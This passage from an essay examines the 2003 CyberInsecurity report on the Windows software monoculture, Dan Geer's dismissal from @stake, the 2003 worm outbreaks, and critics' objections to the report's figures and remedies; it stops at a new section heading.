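# The software monoculture debate: the 2003 report on Microsoft, its critics, and dependence on a few foundation models

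## The 2003 report and the dismissal of Dan Geer

A software monoculture is a population of computers in which so many run the same software that one flaw exposes most of them. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy the whole crop of a region planted with one variety. Security specialists began applying it to computers in the late 1990s, when Microsoft's Windows was becoming the operating system (the program that runs a computer's hardware and all its other programs) on nearly every desktop computer. The argument reached a wide public in September 2003, when *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) called the dominance of Windows a danger to national security. Dan Geer, the lead author, lost his job at almost the same time.

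Critics answered that Windows machines differ from one another more than the comparison with crops suggests, that uniform systems are easier to configure and repair, and that a second or third operating system would add little protection. The same disagreement now extends to foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data. Many companies build their products on these models.

### Flaws, patches and worms

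Large programs contain many programming mistakes. *Information Security* (Dacey, 2003), testimony to Congress from its audit office two weeks before the report appeared, cited estimates of as many as 20 flaws per thousand lines of code. At that rate, Windows 2000, which reportedly had about 35 million lines, could have contained up to 700,000 flaws. Most such flaws do not affect security. A flaw that an attacker can use is a vulnerability, and a program or technique that uses a particular vulnerability is an exploit.

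A patch is a change that a software maker issues to remove a flaw, and it protects only the computers that have it installed. In 2003, Richard Pethia was director of the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a federally funded centre for Internet security at Carnegie Mellon University. He told Congress that year that months or years could pass before a patch reached 90 to 95 percent of the vulnerable machines (Pethia, 2003, *Testimony of Richard D. Pethia*).

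A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer without anyone's help. A virus, as Pethia used the word, needs a person to do something first, such as open an email attachment. Uniformity helps worms spread because an exploit written for one computer works on every other computer with the same flaw, and each infected computer can attack others.

### The worms of 2003

The Slammer worm began spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. It exploited a flaw in SQL Server, Microsoft's database program, and in a related Microsoft database engine. In *Slammer Worm Dissection*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) reconstructed the outbreak from traffic reaching networks they monitored. The worm fitted into one 404-byte packet, and each infected machine sent copies to random addresses as fast as its connection allowed, without waiting for replies. After about three minutes,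 the infected machines were together probing more than 55 million addresses a second. Within ten minutes, the worm had reached more than 90 percent of vulnerable computers.

Moore and colleagues recorded 74,856 infected addresses, which they treat as a minimum. Slammer's traffic alone did the harm, since the worm carried no destructive code. Airlines cancelled flights, part of Bank of America's cash machine network failed, and data-entry terminals went down at the emergency call service of Bellevue, Washington. Microsoft had issued a patch six months earlier, in July 2002, but according to press reports that Dacey cited, the worm still got into some of Microsoft's own systems.

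In August, Blaster attacked Windows itself. On 28 June a group of researchers called Last Stage of Delirium had told Microsoft of a flaw in the part of Windows that lets one computer request a service from another. Microsoft announced the flaw and released a patch on 16 July. On 25 July another group, Xfocus, published code that exploited the flaw, and on 11 August somebody released the worm. *Oral Statement of Scott Culp*, given on Microsoft's behalf, puts the time users had to install the patch at 26 days. Blaster could crash the machines it entered, and it forced the Maryland Motor Vehicle Administration to close. Its author had also programmed it to flood the website where users downloaded Microsoft's patches, but Microsoft prevented that attack by taking the site down.

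Estimates of Blaster's reach differ by a factor of more than a hundred, partly because they cover different periods. Dacey gave a figure of more than 120,000 computers in the first 36 hours, and Pethia gave 336,000 after 24 hours. In April 2004 Microsoft put the total since August at 8 million or more, and probably nearer 16 million, according to HITB's *MSBlast epidemic far larger than believed* (2004), a repost of a CNET story. Microsoft counted the machines that its update service found infected between January and April, and the higher total may include some machines more than once. Even the lower total is about a hundred times the number of infections Moore and colleagues recorded for Slammer. Blaster exposed far more computers because it exploited a flaw in the operating system that nearly everybody ran, while Slammer exploited one in a database program.

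SoBig.F followed a week after Blaster. It travelled as an email attachment, under subject lines such as "Thank you!" or "Your details". According to CERT/CC's *W32/Sobig.F Worm* (2003), it ran only when the recipient opened the attachment or had an email program that opened attachments automatically. It then searched the computer's files for addresses and mailed itself to them. CERT/CC called it a worm, though on Pethia's definition it was closer to a virus. Patching Windows gave no protection, because SoBig.F relied on people's trust and on software that would run whatever arrived in the mail. It installed itself in the Windows folder, so it spread more easily because so many of the world's desktops ran Windows.

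The available figures for SoBig.F's reach are counts of messages, not machines. MessageLabs, which filtered email for corporate clients, told the Associated Press that it had stopped more than a million copies in one day, or one in every 17 messages it scanned, Fox News reported. The worm's author had set it to stop spreading on 10 September.

These outbreaks were recent when *CyberInsecurity* came out, and the report described them somewhat loosely. It said that Slammer and Nimda, a worm of 2001, had attacked millions of Windows computers. The recorded infections came to about 75,000 for Slammer and, in Dacey's testimony, hundreds of thousands for Nimda. The report also repeated an estimate by the London firm mi2g that SoBig had caused nearly $30 billion of damage. Six weeks later Pethia put the damage from SoBig.F at a little over $500 million. The two estimates may not cover the same versions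 of the program, but a sixtyfold gap is a reason not to rely on either. Microsoft's own count of Blaster infections is better evidence for the report's argument, but it was published half a year too late to be included.

The report gave two figures for the dominance of Windows. The research firm IDC found that Windows made up 94 percent of the consumer client software (software for the computers people use directly, as opposed to servers) sold in the United States in 2002. OneStat.com, an online research company, put the worldwide share of Windows above 97 percent. The two figures measure different things, but the difference hardly matters for the report's argument.

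### Where the argument came from

In *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, Geer wrote in December 2005 that the report's seven authors had invented nothing and had only been the first to put everything in one place. He thought the word "monoculture" probably went back to Stephanie Forrest, a computer scientist at the University of New Mexico, and a 1997 workshop. In their paper from that workshop, *Building Diverse Computer Systems*, Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997) observed that diversity makes living systems robust and that computers have remarkably little of it. They proposed adding diversity by randomising software automatically.

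Paul Strassmann, a former chief information officer at General Foods and Kraft who had also held posts in the Department of Defense, lectured on information terrorism at the National Defense University. Strassmann (1998) warned in *Microsoft*, a column for the trade paper *Computerworld*, that clever people would look for a single fatal flaw in systems that every American computer was coming to share. He wrote that no agricultural expert would plant Kansas, Ohio, Illinois and Iowa with the same strain of seed. The Justice Department was then suing Microsoft under the antitrust laws, and Strassmann thought the case should consider national security as well as harm to consumers. He had little faith in government inspectors and wanted buyers to demand warranties backed by insurance.

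Strassmann's *the pernicious characteristics of monocultures*, a later version for the broadcaster PBS, sets out the farming comparison at length. It defines monoculture as growing the same crop on the same land year after year, but a worm's spread depends on how many machines are alike at the same time. Strassmann's main example, the Irish potato famine of 1845–49, fits computing better. Nearly half the population lived almost entirely on potatoes, growers relied heavily on one or two varieties, and when a blight arrived from North America, about 1.1 million people died of hunger and related disease.

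The comparison had reached the general press by the spring of 1999. After the Melissa virus spread through office email systems, Salon (1999) pointed out that many of the organisations reporting infections had put every employee on the same operating system, word processor and email program. John Quarterman, who had worked on computer networks since the 1970s, took up the theme in "Monoculture Considered Harmful", published in the journal *First Monday* in January 2002. He drew a parallel with the cotton economy of the early twentieth century, which a beetle, the boll weevil, nearly ruined (abstract quoted in Dash, 2006).

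### The authors and their publisher

Quarterman was one of the seven who signed *CyberInsecurity*. Geer, who held a Harvard doctorate in biostatistics, was chief technology officer of @stake, a security consultancy in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Charles Pfleeger had written a standard college textbook on computer security. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer, had founded the security company Counterpane. Perry Metzger, a consultant, had helped to design several of the Internet's security protocols, and Rebecca Bace had led the National Security Agency's first major research programme on detecting intruders. Only Peter Gutmann, of the University of Auckland, held a university post. They argued that one attack could cascade through computers running the same software, that Microsoft's business practices maintained this uniformity, and that governments should intervene.

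The report's publisher was the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a Washington trade group whose members included some of Microsoft's largest rivals. In the introduction, the CCIA recalled that it had warned of the security dangers of software monopolies during the American antitrust proceedings and had later urged the European Union to act. According to the Associated Press (2004), in *Expert*, the CCIA had aggressively backed the case to break up Microsoft.

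The CCIA stated that the authors had reached their conclusions independently. Bridis (2003) reported in *Technology Firm With Ties to Microsoft Fires Executive Over Criticism*, an Associated Press story, that the CCIA funded the report, but the authors told the *Boston Herald* that nobody had paid them to produce it. These accounts could both be true if the association covered publication costs and paid the authors nothing. The CCIA's interest as publisher is a good reason to read the passages on Microsoft's motives with care, but it matters less for the claim about shared flaws, which Forrest and Strassmann had made years earlier.

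### The dismissal, day by day

Microsoft was a client of @stake, which had examined some of Microsoft's software designs for security problems. Geer described himself as a founding employee of @stake and said he had expected to stay for good.

@stake later gave Tuesday 23 September, the day before the report was published, as Geer's last day of employment. Sean Sundwall, a Microsoft spokesman, told the *Boston Herald* that @stake had contacted Microsoft late that night to express disappointment in the report and to say that Geer's opinion was not @stake's. *Critique of Microsoft eyed in firing* (Fitzgerald, 2003) reported that Lona Therrien, a spokeswoman for @stake, said she knew nothing about any such contact.

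On the morning of Wednesday 24 September, Geer joined a conference call with journalists. According to Fisher (2003), in *Security Expert Geer Sounds Off on Dismissal*, he told them that he worked for @stake but was speaking only for himself. The CCIA presented the report that afternoon at its annual Washington gathering. Udell's *Monoculture on the Potomac* reproduced the programme, which listed a panel with people from Congress and the press, followed by a dinner cruise on a former presidential yacht.

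On 25 September @stake announced that Geer no longer worked there. In a statement that the E-Commerce Times printed, the company said that it had not sanctioned Geer's part in the report or its release, and that the report's "values and opinions" were not in line with its own. The company declined to say whether he had resigned or been fired.

On Friday, *Computerworld* published a story by Dan Verton. Stormwalker (2003), in *More on Dan Geer*, a message to a security mailing list, reproduces two passages from it. In one, an @stake official who would not be named confirmed that the company had fired Geer. The official said a corporate officer should have known Microsoft was a client, and that the issue was respect for clients, not the content of the report. In the other, Chris Wysopal, @stake's director of research, said the company did not dispute the basic premise that diverse technology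 carries less risk than uniform technology. He objected to how the authors had positioned the report and to many of its conclusions, and called it a bit one-sided.

Wysopal also told Bridis that Geer had presented his own views as the company's consensus. That claim is hard to reconcile with Fisher's account of the conference call, though Geer's job title appeared on the report and the journalists on the call heard it too.

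The accounts also disagree about the dates. The company said Geer left on Tuesday. Geer told the *Herald* that he learned on Wednesday that he had lost his job, and somebody familiar with the matter told Bridis that @stake executives had fired him by telephone on Thursday morning. Geer compared the various statements to a Venn diagram whose circles do not overlap when he spoke to Fisher. The company may have decided on Tuesday and told him afterwards, or it may have chosen the date later. Either way, it is unclear whether he heard on Wednesday or Thursday.

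People most wanted to know whether Microsoft had asked for the dismissal. Both companies denied that it had. Will Rodger of the CCIA said the affair had the hallmarks of revenge, but added that he knew only what the newspapers had reported. Geer said the truth would be "forever impossible to ascertain" and suggested that a company as powerful as Microsoft would not have needed to ask. Schneier took the same view in *Firing Spurs Unease* (Fisher, 2003).

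No document or witness shows that Microsoft asked @stake for anything. The only contact anyone described was @stake contacting Microsoft, and that account came from Microsoft's own spokesman. There is better support for the explanation that @stake acted to protect its relations with a client, because someone inside the company said so, though anonymously. This explanation also fits Schneier's suspicion, since a firm that fears losing a large client can act without being told to.

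### The fear of speaking out

Some researchers took the dismissal as a warning. Schneier told Bridis that Microsoft's position had a "huge chilling effect", and that other experts had supported the report in private but could not put their names to it. Geer said he had asked nine academic security specialists to sign and that all nine had called the subject too hot for someone in their position. He thought they feared losing research money from Microsoft. Avi Rubin, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University who had read drafts, called the firing a form of intimidation that could be extremely dangerous to society.

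The refusals to sign came before Geer's dismissal, so it cannot have caused them. They suggest that some researchers were already considering how criticizing Microsoft might hurt them, though the evidence is Geer's and Schneier's word. Rubin also declined to sign, but for other reasons. He was then an expert witness in a lawsuit against Microsoft, which suggests he was not afraid of the company.

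On the day of the announcement, CXO Media, which published magazines for security and information chiefs, refused to sell the CCIA a mailing about the report to 140,000 subscribers because it was too sensitive. A spokeswoman said the report seemed a little one-sided. But the website editor of one of the magazines posted a poll about the report and linked to it, according to a *Washington Post* story that Udell quotes.

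The dismissal drew more attention to the report. Marcus Ranum, a security consultant and one of the sceptics, told the Associated Press that the story would barely have been news if @stake had not fired Geer. Schneier compared the dismissal to a church boycott that sends everybody to see the film. By the summer of 2004, Geer was chief scientist at the security company Verdasys and was publicly defending the report against Microsoft's chief security strategist, as eWeek's *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture* recounts.

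The report also drew criticism. Jim Hurley, an analyst at the research firm Aberdeen Group, told the E-Commerce Times that the biological model was "a crock of garbage" and that the real problem was how systems control who has access to what. Udell agreed that the monoculture was a risk but found the paper unsatisfactory, and he expected competition from free software to do more than legislation could.

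### Congress and the research grant

In October 2003 the technology subcommittee of the House Government Reform Committee questioned Steven Cooper, the chief information officer of the Department of Homeland Security, about the government's exposure to a monoculture. The Associated Press reported that Cooper acknowledged the concern and said the department would probably use more Linux and Unix, alternatives to Windows, as a precaution. Geer later said the exchange took place on the House floor, ten days after the report came out. He added that Cooper still ended up with more than 200,000 desktop computers, all running Microsoft software.

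Around the same time, the US National Science Foundation awarded $750,000 to Forrest and to Mike Reiter of Carnegie Mellon University. Geer counted the grant among the report's effects. He may be right, but Forrest had been working on the subject since at least 1997, and the timing alone does not show that the report prompted the award. The grant funded methods of varying software code automatically, the approach in Forrest's paper. Geer and his co-authors wanted governments to require a greater mix of operating systems instead.

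## The case for breaking the Windows monoculture

In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer and colleagues argued that a population of nearly identical computers can fail all at once, whoever wrote the software. They argued separately that Microsoft's methods of keeping its customers had made Windows unusually full of flaws. In his later defences of the paper, Geer relied mainly on the first argument, which is also better supported.

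### Unique targets and cascades

Most attacks on computers harm only the people who own or use them. According to Geer and colleagues, an attack threatens a whole society only when it hits something unique and indispensable or spreads uncontrollably from one machine to the next. Their unique targets included military computers, airport flight control and the machines that handle emergency calls. Later that year, Geer (2003) added the GPS satellites and Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's payment system, in *Monopoly Considered Harmful*, a column for *IEEE Security & Privacy*.

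Protecting a unique target is mostly a matter of money. Its operators know which machine to defend and can protect it with trained staff and several layers of security. The authors thought advanced societies had largely paid for this already.

In a cascade failure, each computer taken over helps to take over others. No single machine matters much, so defenders have nowhere to concentrate their effort. The 2003 report placed the danger at the edges of the network, in homes and offices, where computers were growing more powerful while the average user's skill fell. Microsoft had issued 39 patches by mid-September 2003, but many home users tended not to install them because they did not understand what patches were for. Operators of critical systems also tended not to install them, because they could not risk a patch that broke something.

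Slammer doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. It was a cascade, yet it disrupted an emergency call centre and a bank's cash machines, the kind of system the authors described as well protected. This helps their case, because it means a cascade among ordinary machines can also reach indispensable ones. It also weakens an objection in *CCIA Microsoft report*, a commentary for the news site ZDNet by the software engineer Carroll (2003). Carroll argued that the people who run sensitive installations such as nuclear plants are conservative buyers who would not trust mass-market software. That may be true of nuclear plants, but the operators of many other services that people depend on were less careful.

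In his 2010 essay *Cybersecurity and National Policy*, Geer added global supply chains and complex devices to the list of dangers, arguing that nobody could vouch for every component without a surveillance state.

The 2003 report also tried to measure how fast the danger was growing, but its figures are inconsistent. It assumed that the number of networked computers rose by 50 percent a year and that the computing power a dollar buys doubled every 18 months. Together, these rates imply that total computing power grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year (1.5 × 1.59). That agrees with the report's statement that the power available to attackers doubled every ten months, but not with the factor of 2.7 it gives for the growth in total computing power.

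They then estimated how fast the value of communication was growing. Under one of their rules, a network's value is proportional to 2ᴺ, where N is the number of users, and they wrote that this value grows by a factor of 2¹·⁵, or 2.8, each year. But an increase from N users to 1.5N multiplies 2ᴺ by 2 to the power N/2, which is already about a million billion for a network of only 100 people. The rest of their argument does not depend on these figures.

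### Why spare copies do not help

Engineers usually guard against breakdowns by keeping spares. Suppose a company runs three servers, any one of which can do the work, and each fails on one day in a hundred. If the failures are independent, all three will be down together on one day in a million. But if the servers share a flaw, an attacker who can reach them all can take them all down at once, and adding a fourth identical server would not help.

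Geer and colleagues distinguished redundancy, which protects against random faults, from diversification, which means using more than one kind of computer and brand of operating system. Only diversification limits cascading failures, because an exploit written for one system should fail on another.

Geer later went further in *A Rubicon*, an essay for the Hoover Institution, where he wrote that redundancy adds to risk when the opponent is intelligent, because every copy repeats the weakness. This is right when an attacker needs to break into only one copy, for instance because each holds the same confidential data. More copies then give the attacker more ways in.

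Geer (2024) made the same point in *It Is Time to Act*, published that July, a week after a global computer outage. He wrote that redundant components make random faults less likely to spread through a large system and intentional faults more likely to do so. But whether the copies share the cause of a failure matters more than whether the failure was intentional. A faulty update is an accident, and it can still stop every computer that installs it. Geer had used a better term for this, common-mode failure, in a 2014 Lawfare essay about Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software. Statisticians use the term for separate things failing together because they depend on the same thing.

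The conclusion also requires that different operating systems have different flaws, which the authors took for granted. If two systems share code, or their programmers tend to make the same mistakes, running both gives less protection than the example of the three servers suggests.

### Lock-in and tight integration

The rest of the report's case concerns Microsoft in particular, and includes lock-in, the costs that keep users from leaving a product they would otherwise leave. According to the report, Windows users depended on Office, Microsoft's programs for documents, spreadsheets and email, and needed to exchange files with other Office users. Anyone who switched to a system without Office risked losing that ability, so even people who disliked Windows stayed.

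*CyberInsecurity* argued that Microsoft maintained this dependence through "tight integration", meaning that the connections between its programs were so complex and poorly documented that Microsoft could change them at will and competitors could not use them. The main example was Internet Explorer, the web browser that Microsoft had embedded deep in Windows. Apple's browser, Safari, also shared its page-drawing code with other programs, but Apple supplied that code as an ordinary library that was easy to replace. The report concluded that Microsoft had a commercial reason, but no technical one, for integrating its browser so closely.

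They gave three reasons why tight integration should harm security. Programmers can test and repair loosely connected modules one at a time, whereas tightly connected modules behave like a single large one that nobody fully understands. Designers also tend to examine a module more carefully if they expect unfamiliar software to connect to it than if only other parts of the same product will. Beyond some level of complexity, repairing one flaw is likely to introduce another, a pattern that László Belady and Meir Lehman had described at IBM in the 1970s.

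Carroll rejected nearly all of this. He pointed out that programs written for Linux do not run on a Macintosh either, so every platform locks in its users to some extent. He thought the built-in browser was convenient for programmers, who could reuse its parts, and that Microsoft documented its interfaces well and kept old ones working longer than Apple did.

He is right that leaving any platform is costly. But Windows had such a large share of the market that someone who left it might no longer be able to exchange files with most other computer users, which was not a risk in leaving a minor platform. Neither side supported its claims about the quality of Microsoft's documentation with more than a few examples.

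### The arithmetic of flaws

Geer and colleagues tried to quantify the harm that complexity does. They began with a rule of thumb, which they attributed to software quality specialists, that complexity grows as the square of the amount of code. Under this rule, if a program's code grows by a fraction g in a year, its complexity grows by (1 + g)² − 1.

The 2003 report put code growth at 35 percent a year for Windows NT, the version of Windows for businesses. If complexity grows with the square of code size, it would rise by about 82 percent a year (1.35² ≈ 1.82), which the report rounded to 80. For Internet Explorer, the report gave code growth of 220 percent and a rise in complexity of 380 percent. The 380 figure is a mistake that comes from squaring 2.2. Code that grows by 220 percent becomes 3.2 times as large, and 3.2² is 10.24, so complexity would rise by about 920 percent.

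The likely source of the growth rates confirms this reading. *Spending Moore's Dividend* (Larus, 2008), a technical report from Microsoft's research division, reproduces a slide by Nathan Myhrvold, a senior Microsoft executive in the 1990s. The slide gives annual growth of 33.9 percent for Windows NT and 221 percent for browser code. It also says the browser code doubled every 216 days, which would make it about 3.2 times as large in a year. The slip therefore made the 2003 report's case look weaker than its assumptions implied.

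More seriously, the rates were out of date. The slide dates from 1997, and Larus found that the growth of Windows fell well below the earlier exponential trend soon afterwards. *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Systems* (Alhazmi, Malaiya and Ray, 2005) puts Windows NT 4.0 (July 1996) at 16 million lines and its successor, Windows 2000 (February 2000), at 35 million, which is growth of about 24 percent a year. *The long-term growth rate of evolving software* (2017), a study of 404 million lines of code, found a median of 21 percent.

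The report called Microsoft's growth rates "indisputably industry outliers". For Windows, this was wrong by 2003 and may never have been right. The code of Red Hat Linux, a leading version of the free operating system, grew by more than 60 percent in about a year, between versions 6.2 and 7.1, according to *Counting Source Lines of Code (SLOC)*.

The boldest claim in *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly* is that the default assumption must be that Microsoft's products had 15 to 35 times as many flaws as its competitors' products. The report cites "consensus estimates" that Microsoft's operating systems had 4 to 6 times as much code as rival systems. It squares that ratio, which gives 16 to 36, and rounds the result to 15 to 35.

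That last step assumes that flaws rise in proportion to complexity, and the authors gave no evidence for this. If flaws instead rose in proportion to the amount of code, as the usual measure of flaws per thousand lines implies, the same estimates would give 4 to 6 times as many flaws. Even that would be a rough guess. In a 1998 review of research on predicting flaws, Norman Fenton and Martin Neil concluded that existing models could not predict them accurately from size and complexity alone, as *What you can and cannot do with the basic metrics* recounts.

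Alhazmi and colleagues provide a way to test the claim. They collected the vulnerabilities known by January 2005 in several versions of Windows and Red Hat Linux:

| System | Released | Lines of code (millions) | Known vulnerabilities | Per million lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows NT 4.0 | July 1996 | 16 | 179 | 11.2 |
| Windows 98 | June 1998 | 18 | 66 | 3.7 |
| Windows 2000 | February 2000 | 35 | 170 | 4.9 |
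| Windows XP | October 2001 | 40 | 88 | 2.2 |
| Red Hat Linux 6.2 | March 2000 | 17 | 118 | 6.9 |
| Red Hat Linux 7.1 | April 2001 | 30 | 164 | 5.5 |

Windows 2000 and Red Hat Linux 7.1 were close in size and had almost the same number of known vulnerabilities. The square rule fails within the Windows family too. Windows 2000 had more than twice as much code as NT 4.0, so the rule predicts nearly five times as many vulnerabilities, but it had slightly fewer. Windows 98 was about the size of NT 4.0 but had little more than a third as many vulnerabilities. Alhazmi and colleagues suggested that NT, as a server system, exposed more of its code to outsiders and was tested more thoroughly.

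These counts include only the vulnerabilities people had found, and people had had less time to search the newer systems. Colorado State University (2006) reported that the count for Windows XP had reached 173 by June 2006, or 4.3 per million lines. The sizes are not strictly comparable either. A Linux distribution such as Red Hat's includes a browser and many other programs, and counting only its kernel, the core of the system, would make Linux look far smaller than Windows. *CyberInsecurity* did not explain what its estimate of 4 to 6 times had counted.

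The research firm Forrester counted security flaws over the twelve months to the end of May 2003, shortly before the monoculture report came out. It found 128 in Windows and between 176 and 286 in each of four Linux distributions, TechNewsWorld reported. At the monoculture report's ratio, 128 flaws in Windows would have meant between four and nine in a rival system. The Linux distributors complained in Debian's *Joint Statement about GNU/Linux Security* (2004) that Forrester had treated all flaws as equally serious. The complaint was fair, because the Windows flaws did tend to be more severe, but it does not support the monoculture report's claim about the number of flaws.

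The claim that Windows had 15 to 35 times as many flaws should therefore be dropped. The argument about cascades does not depend on it, because an attacker needs only one suitable flaw in software that nearly everybody runs. The report acknowledges at the end that its comments would apply to any company with similar dominance.

### How Geer refined the argument

In *Monopoly Considered Harmful*, Geer still argued that worms spread most easily when all platforms are exactly alike. This left him open to the objection that no two Windows computers have quite the same settings, patches and added programs.

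In *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?*, a speech for a public debate with Microsoft's chief security strategist, Geer (2004) gave a better definition of a monoculture. He said that one exists when the share of machines with a common vulnerability passes a critical threshold, even if the machines are not identical. Blaster, for example, needed one flawed Windows service and could spread regardless of nearly everything else on the machine. The new definition was harder to apply because Geer gave no figure for the threshold in the speech and warned that people might recognise it only after they had crossed it.

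The speech also shifted attention to flaws that were not yet public. Geer observed that every global outbreak so far had exploited a publicly known flaw. Users could patch such flaws, though slowly. The security company Qualys had found that patching has a half-life, a fixed period in which half of the remaining vulnerable machines receive the patch. Reaching 95 percent takes more than four half-lives. When only an attacker knows of a flaw, patching has not begun, and every machine that runs the software is exposed.

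Geer offered two pieces of evidence that such secret knowledge existed. The first was that people found new vulnerabilities in Windows 2000 within a week after some of its source code leaked in February 2004. He inferred that national laboratories able to study the code must have found these and others long before. His second was the Witty worm, which attacked a security product less than 48 hours after a flaw in it was announced. Because the worm was well written and started from more than a hundred computers at once, Geer thought its author had known of the flaw before the announcement.

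Both inferences are plausible, but neither is proof. Witty is also an odd example for an argument about Windows, because only a minority of users ran the product it attacked. Its author evidently did not need a dominant target.

Geer also worried that worms could give different machines the same weakness. Nimda could enter a computer through any of five vulnerabilities, so a worm like it might infect ten machines with different weaknesses and install the same back door on all of them. A skilled attacker could wait for an amateur's worm to spread and then use the back doors. The amateurs also made skilled attackers harder to notice. Geer cited Quarterman's estimate that perhaps 10 percent of the traffic on the Internet's main links came from machines scanning for targets.

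Some critics asked why, if uniformity is dangerous, nobody objects to TCP, the protocol (set of shared rules) by which nearly all computers on the Internet exchange data. Geer replied in the speech that software can become a monoculture but a protocol is not one, because many programmers can write different software that follows the same rules.

Geer's example was a set of attacks on SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment. SNMP messages follow a notation called ASN.1, which is so complicated that few people write compilers that translate it into working code. According to Geer, almost everyone relied on a single ASN.1 compiler, so products from many makers contained the same code. He gave no source for this, but competing products that share a component also share its flaws.

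*Risks of Monoculture*, a column in *Communications of the ACM*, makes clear that software diversity does not protect against weaknesses in a shared protocol. In a SYN flooding attack, for example, the attacker starts many TCP connections and never completes them, which leaves the target waiting. The weakness is in TCP's rules, so switching to a different program that follows the same rules does not remove it. Diversity does help against programming mistakes such as the buffer overflow that Blaster exploited, where a program writes more data into a space than the space can hold.

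The distinction also led Geer to shift his attention away from Windows. By 2014 he thought the monoculture problem in critical infrastructure lay in small devices and the chips that run them, according to a passage of his quoted in Slashdot's *OpenSSL the new face of technology monoculture*.

### The remedies

Geer and colleagues thought that governments could try to change Microsoft's conduct. If that failed, governments should declare a market failure and impose diversity by regulation and by their own example. Their main proposals were these:

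- No operating system should make up more than 50 percent of the installed computers in a government or a critical industry.
- Microsoft should have to offer Office, Internet Explorer, its server programs and its development tools on a long list of platforms. One version of this rule would have barred it from releasing Office for any single platform until it had comparable versions for Linux and Mac OS X.
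- Microsoft should have to publish the interfaces to the major parts of Windows and Office, help others to build replacements for those parts, and work with other companies on future interfaces.
- Users harmed by security flaws should be able to sue. In extreme cases the law should treat a failure as an offence in itself from its first appearance on the network.

The 2003 report rejected the best-known remedy, which was to split Microsoft into an operating system company and an applications company. It argued that a split would create two monopolies and leave users just as locked in, with software just as uniform. On this point, at least, it differed from the CCIA, which had backed a break-up. It did suggest dividing Office into separate components with open interfaces.

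The proposals depend on one another. A 50 percent limit would be very expensive for an office whose documents open properly only in Windows, and the rules on Office and interfaces would lower that cost. The authors gave no calculation to support the limit. They wrote that it would "moot monoculture risk", but if two systems each ran half the computers, a flaw in either would still expose half of them.

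Carroll also noticed that the report placed the growing risk with unskilled home users, yet its limit covered governments and critical industries. He asked whether shops would have to sell different systems to customers in rotation. The rules on Office would have affected home users indirectly, by making Linux or a Macintosh more practical, but the report did not estimate how many would switch.

Liability might even reduce diversity. As *Risks of Monoculture* points out, the richest companies are best able to survive lawsuits, so the rule could drive out Microsoft's smaller rivals.

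By 2010 Geer had lost confidence in some of these tools. In *Cybersecurity and National Policy* he dismissed as a "pleasant fiction" the hope that government purchasing could push the market towards secure products, since more than 90 percent of computers were in private hands. He expected that regulating software quality would drive the business to China. He also acknowledged that organisations kept choosing monocultures because making systems almost entirely alike was the only hope of managing them consistently. He now recommended aiming for the ability to keep working after a successful attack.

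### How much the biology carries

The 2003 report used farming mainly as an illustration. Geer relied on biology much more in the 2004 speech. He proposed as a null hypothesis that the lessons of the natural world apply to computing, so anyone who disagreed would have to prove that they did not.

Arguing from nature is weak. Nature offers many lessons, some of them conflicting, and the hypothesis includes no rule for choosing which ones apply to an office network. Geer himself mentioned that all known life shares the same basic metabolism, the citric acid cycle, so nature also tolerates uniformity in some essential parts. Software also differs from crops because its manufacturer can send a repair to every copy overnight.

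Critics objected to the comparison with biology because mutations are random, whereas people write worms on purpose. Geer answered that purpose only speeds up selection. *Risks of Monoculture* suggests that the case for diversity may even be stronger in computing, because an attacker who can choose targets has a reason to prefer the most common system.

The core of the argument rests on shared flaws, cascading failures and spare systems that fail together. These are matters of software and probability, so the argument doesn't depend on biology. The Slammer and Blaster worms had demonstrated the first two. In his 2024 essay, Geer restates the case in terms of dependence and correlated risk, without analogies to potatoes or bacteria.

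The comparison with biology is least helpful in choosing a remedy. Geer argued that even single-celled life avoids monoculture, because perhaps 1 percent of the *E. coli* in a person's gut are mutants, some of which would survive almost any single threat. But this is variation within one species, and its closest counterpart in computing is the automatic randomising of a single program, which Forrest had proposed in 1997. It gives little support to a rule that offices must buy a second operating system.

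## The case that diversity is overrated

Microsoft had answered the monoculture argument before Geer and his co-authors published their report. Strassmann's comparison with the potato famine drew a reply from Steven Lipner, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, and Howard Schmidt, its chief security officer. In *monocultures are for potatoes, not computers*, they pointed out that a farmer whose potatoes catch a disease has to find or breed another variety, whereas programmers can change software that is already in use. Their example was a security update for Outlook, Microsoft's email program, which millions of users could install the day after it appeared.

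The 2003 worms Slammer and Blaster exposed a weakness in this reply. They spread even though patches were available, because so many users had not installed them. Critics of the 2003 report raised objections that are harder to answer.

### Are Windows computers really alike?

Marcus Ranum, the security consultant, denied that there was a monoculture at all. In an essay that Geer quoted at length in his 2004 speech, Ranum wrote that his own system was not just Windows, and that its security depended on a "bewildering combination" of default settings, patches, firewall rules, browser settings and antivirus files. He argued that computers would become a monoculture only if they all had the same programs, security policy, antivirus product and patches, which he was sure would never happen. Two years later, in *Re*, a message to a mailing list about firewalls, Ranum (2005) still called the whole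 concept of a software monoculture ridiculous "at this time".

Dave Aucsmith of Microsoft objected to the wording of the usual claim that networks of computers running "essentially the same software" face a higher risk of cascading failures. In *Monocultures are hard to find in practice*, Aucsmith (2003) questioned both the concept of "essentially the same software" and the meaning of "cascading failures". He had a point, because software comes in many versions and configurations, and the definition Geer used in 2003 did not specify how similar two copies had to be.

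Blaster gives these objections some support, because the way people managed Windows evidently made a large difference. *Monoculture or Mass Hysteria?* (2003), a commentary by the industry analyst firm RedMonk, observed that organisations with firewalls on individual machines, as well as at the edge of the network, suffered relatively little damage from Blaster. Those that had installed the patch did not have to worry about that flaw.

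Geer replied that computers need only share a vulnerability to form a monoculture, and that Ranum was picturing identical computers. The differences Ranum listed reduce the number of computers an attacker can reach through any one flaw, sometimes by a lot, but they did not stop the Blaster worm from infecting millions.

Some of those differences also protect better than others. Patches don't protect against a flaw that only an attacker knows about. Default settings make computers more alike, since everyone who keeps them has the same ones. Firewalls are Ranum's best example, because they can block a worm that nobody has seen before. His argument shows that a single flaw will rarely expose every Windows computer, but Geer's definition doesn't require a flaw to expose all of them.

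### The cost of variety

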